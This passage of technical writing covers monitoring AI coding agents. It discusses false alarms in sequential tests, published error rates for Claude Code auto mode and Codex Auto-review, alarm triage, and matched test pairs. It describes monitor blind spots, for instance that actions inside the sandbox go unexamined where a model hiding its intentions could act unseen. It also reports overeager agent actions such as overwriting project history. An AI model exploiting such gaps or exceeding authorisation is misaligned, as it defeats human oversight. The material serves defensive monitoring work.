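The example server would also trigger such an alarm. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) built an e-process that compares how well a Markov chain and independent draws explain a record. On the server's load readings, the logarithm of the e-process would grow by about 0.085 per step, so a 5% test would usually raise an alarm within a few hundred steps of ordinary operation. In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) design conformal martingales specifically to detect Markov dependence. Because these tests are meant to detect dependence, it is a mistake to read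 their alarms as evidence of a fault.

If the context never changes, as when a server stays in one mode all day, the readings are exchangeable even though earlier ones help predict later ones. A test of exchangeability therefore raises an alarm when the context switches, even if the switch is normal, but not when it stays fixed.

A monitor can also create memory by reusing the same values in successive scores. Han and colleagues scored 96-step forecasts at every step, so neighbouring scores shared 95 of their 96 target values. In simulations with no change to detect, a conformal martingale with a 5% false-alarm limit raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs when scores overlapped, compared with two or three when every score used fresh values. Taking only every 96th score restored the guarantee for a fixed, correct forecaster, but left the monitor far fewer chances to detect a fault quickly.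 An agent monitor that rescores an overlapping window of the transcript at every step would probably have the same problem.

In real data on electricity, traffic and weather, all 135 runs without injected faults also raised at least one alarm. Those data may contain real changes, so the simulation is better evidence that reuse causes false alarms.

An engineer can still use a test of exchangeability by giving it one score per session. Steps within a session can then depend on each other in any way, and an alarm means that the sessions have changed over time. But such a test can't stop a single bad session.

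| Method | What it assumes about normal data | Effect of ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a threshold for independent steps | Steps are independent | Usually more false alarms |
| CUSUM or e-process based on likelihood ratios | The normal model is right, including its memory | None if the model is right |
| Conformal test martingale on steps | Step scores are exchangeable | Can raise an alarm without any change |
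| Highest score per session | Calibration and new sessions come from the same population | None within a session |

### What developers report about their own monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for monitors that check a coding agent's actions before they take effect. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's monitor uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from influencing the classifier's decision by arguing that an action is safe, and leaving out the outputs keeps malicious instructions in files from reaching the classifier.

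Including the missing text made the classifier worse at detecting "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so the user's request was the most important context for it to have.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags the input, the second checks the same input using step-by-step reasoning.

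OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for the coding agent Codex, which normally runs in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent evaluates the request based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

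| Monitor | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% |

These rows don't show which product is safer. Anthropic's miss rates come from only 52 real actions, so the 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 30%. OpenAI used synthetic cases. Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, which made up 9,280 of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen.

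In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had the relevant message but misinterpreted it.

An independent stress test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The test varied how much damage an action could do and how risky its setting was, so the actions weren't a sample of normal use. The figures also don't measure the classifier alone, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through without running it.

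In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's actions and replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier doesn't see tool outputs, which may help it avoid the decline that Martin and Roger found in very long transcripts.

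These false positive rates are all per action or per request. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. Anthropic makes wrong blocks less disruptive by letting the agent try a safer approach, and hands control to a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. But the total never resets, so an agent with the same error rate would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. A limit that works for ordinary sessions may therefore interrupt very long ones in which nothing is wrong.

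### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a good session-level monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, people would need about 250 hours a day to investigate them all.

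A slower second check on the flagged sessions can make this manageable. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of its correct detections. If a second check did equally well on whole sessions, it would leave 47 false alarms and eight correct detections, or about 14 hours of work. It would also miss one more bad session a day on average.

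Because the second check examines only about 1% of sessions, it can use far more resources per session than the first. It could read the full transcript, look up permissions, or rerun part of the task with one input changed. This extra context matters because two checks that lack the same fact tend to make the same mistakes. If the first monitor flags every approved change of task and the second has no record of approvals either, most of those false alarms may survive. The engineer should therefore measure the second check's error rates on sessions that the first has flagged, not on ordinary sessions.

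Acting on an alarm can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues used alarms to call in a stronger model, which inspected the task and recent steps and could correct the agent. This rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. But when they reran 46 successful tasks that had triggered false alarms, only 38 succeeded again. Some of the eight losses may be due to chance, because agents don't always repeat a success.

### Four pairs of test cases

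Average accuracy on a general benchmark can mask the errors that hidden state causes. A more useful test set contains matched pairs in which the visible steps are as similar as possible and only the relevant context differs.

| What the pair tests | Normal version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change of regime | The user asks the agent to stop fixing a web page and migrate a database | The agent starts the same migration without being asked |
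| Order of events | The agent gets a program reviewed, then sends it live traffic | The agent sends it live traffic, then gets it reviewed |
| Regime that gets stuck | The agent waits 20 minutes for test results, then continues | The agent keeps waiting for hours |
| Same event early and late | The agent deletes a file with permission, at step 10 or step 5,000 | The agent deletes it without permission, at step 10 or step 5,000 |

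In the first pair, the normal version measures false alarms when work changes for a good reason. Some of these changes should lead to regimes that are not in the training data. The faulty version tests whether the monitor has learned to accept all migrations.

Both versions of the order pair contain the same actions. A monitor that scores each action separately and averages the scores can't distinguish the two versions, so its AUROC will be 0.5.

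For the stuck regime, the engineer should measure how long the alarm takes after the wait exceeds its normal limit. The normal session should continue with other work until it is as long as the faulty one, because otherwise a monitor that only tracks elapsed time could pass the test.

The last pair tests the effect of history length. The engineer inserts harmless and harmful versions of the same event after histories of different lengths and compares the scores, using several kinds of harmless history so that one unusual topic doesn't skew the result. If both versions score higher late in a session, the monitor will raise more false alarms there. If their scores move closer together, the monitor is getting worse at telling them apart, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

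Building these pairs takes time, and the designers can include only failures they have thought of. Engineers also can't use the pairs to estimate how often a monitor will be wrong in use. For that, they need a separate sample of ordinary sessions. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, they need 299 normal sessions with no alarms, none of them from the data used to set the threshold.
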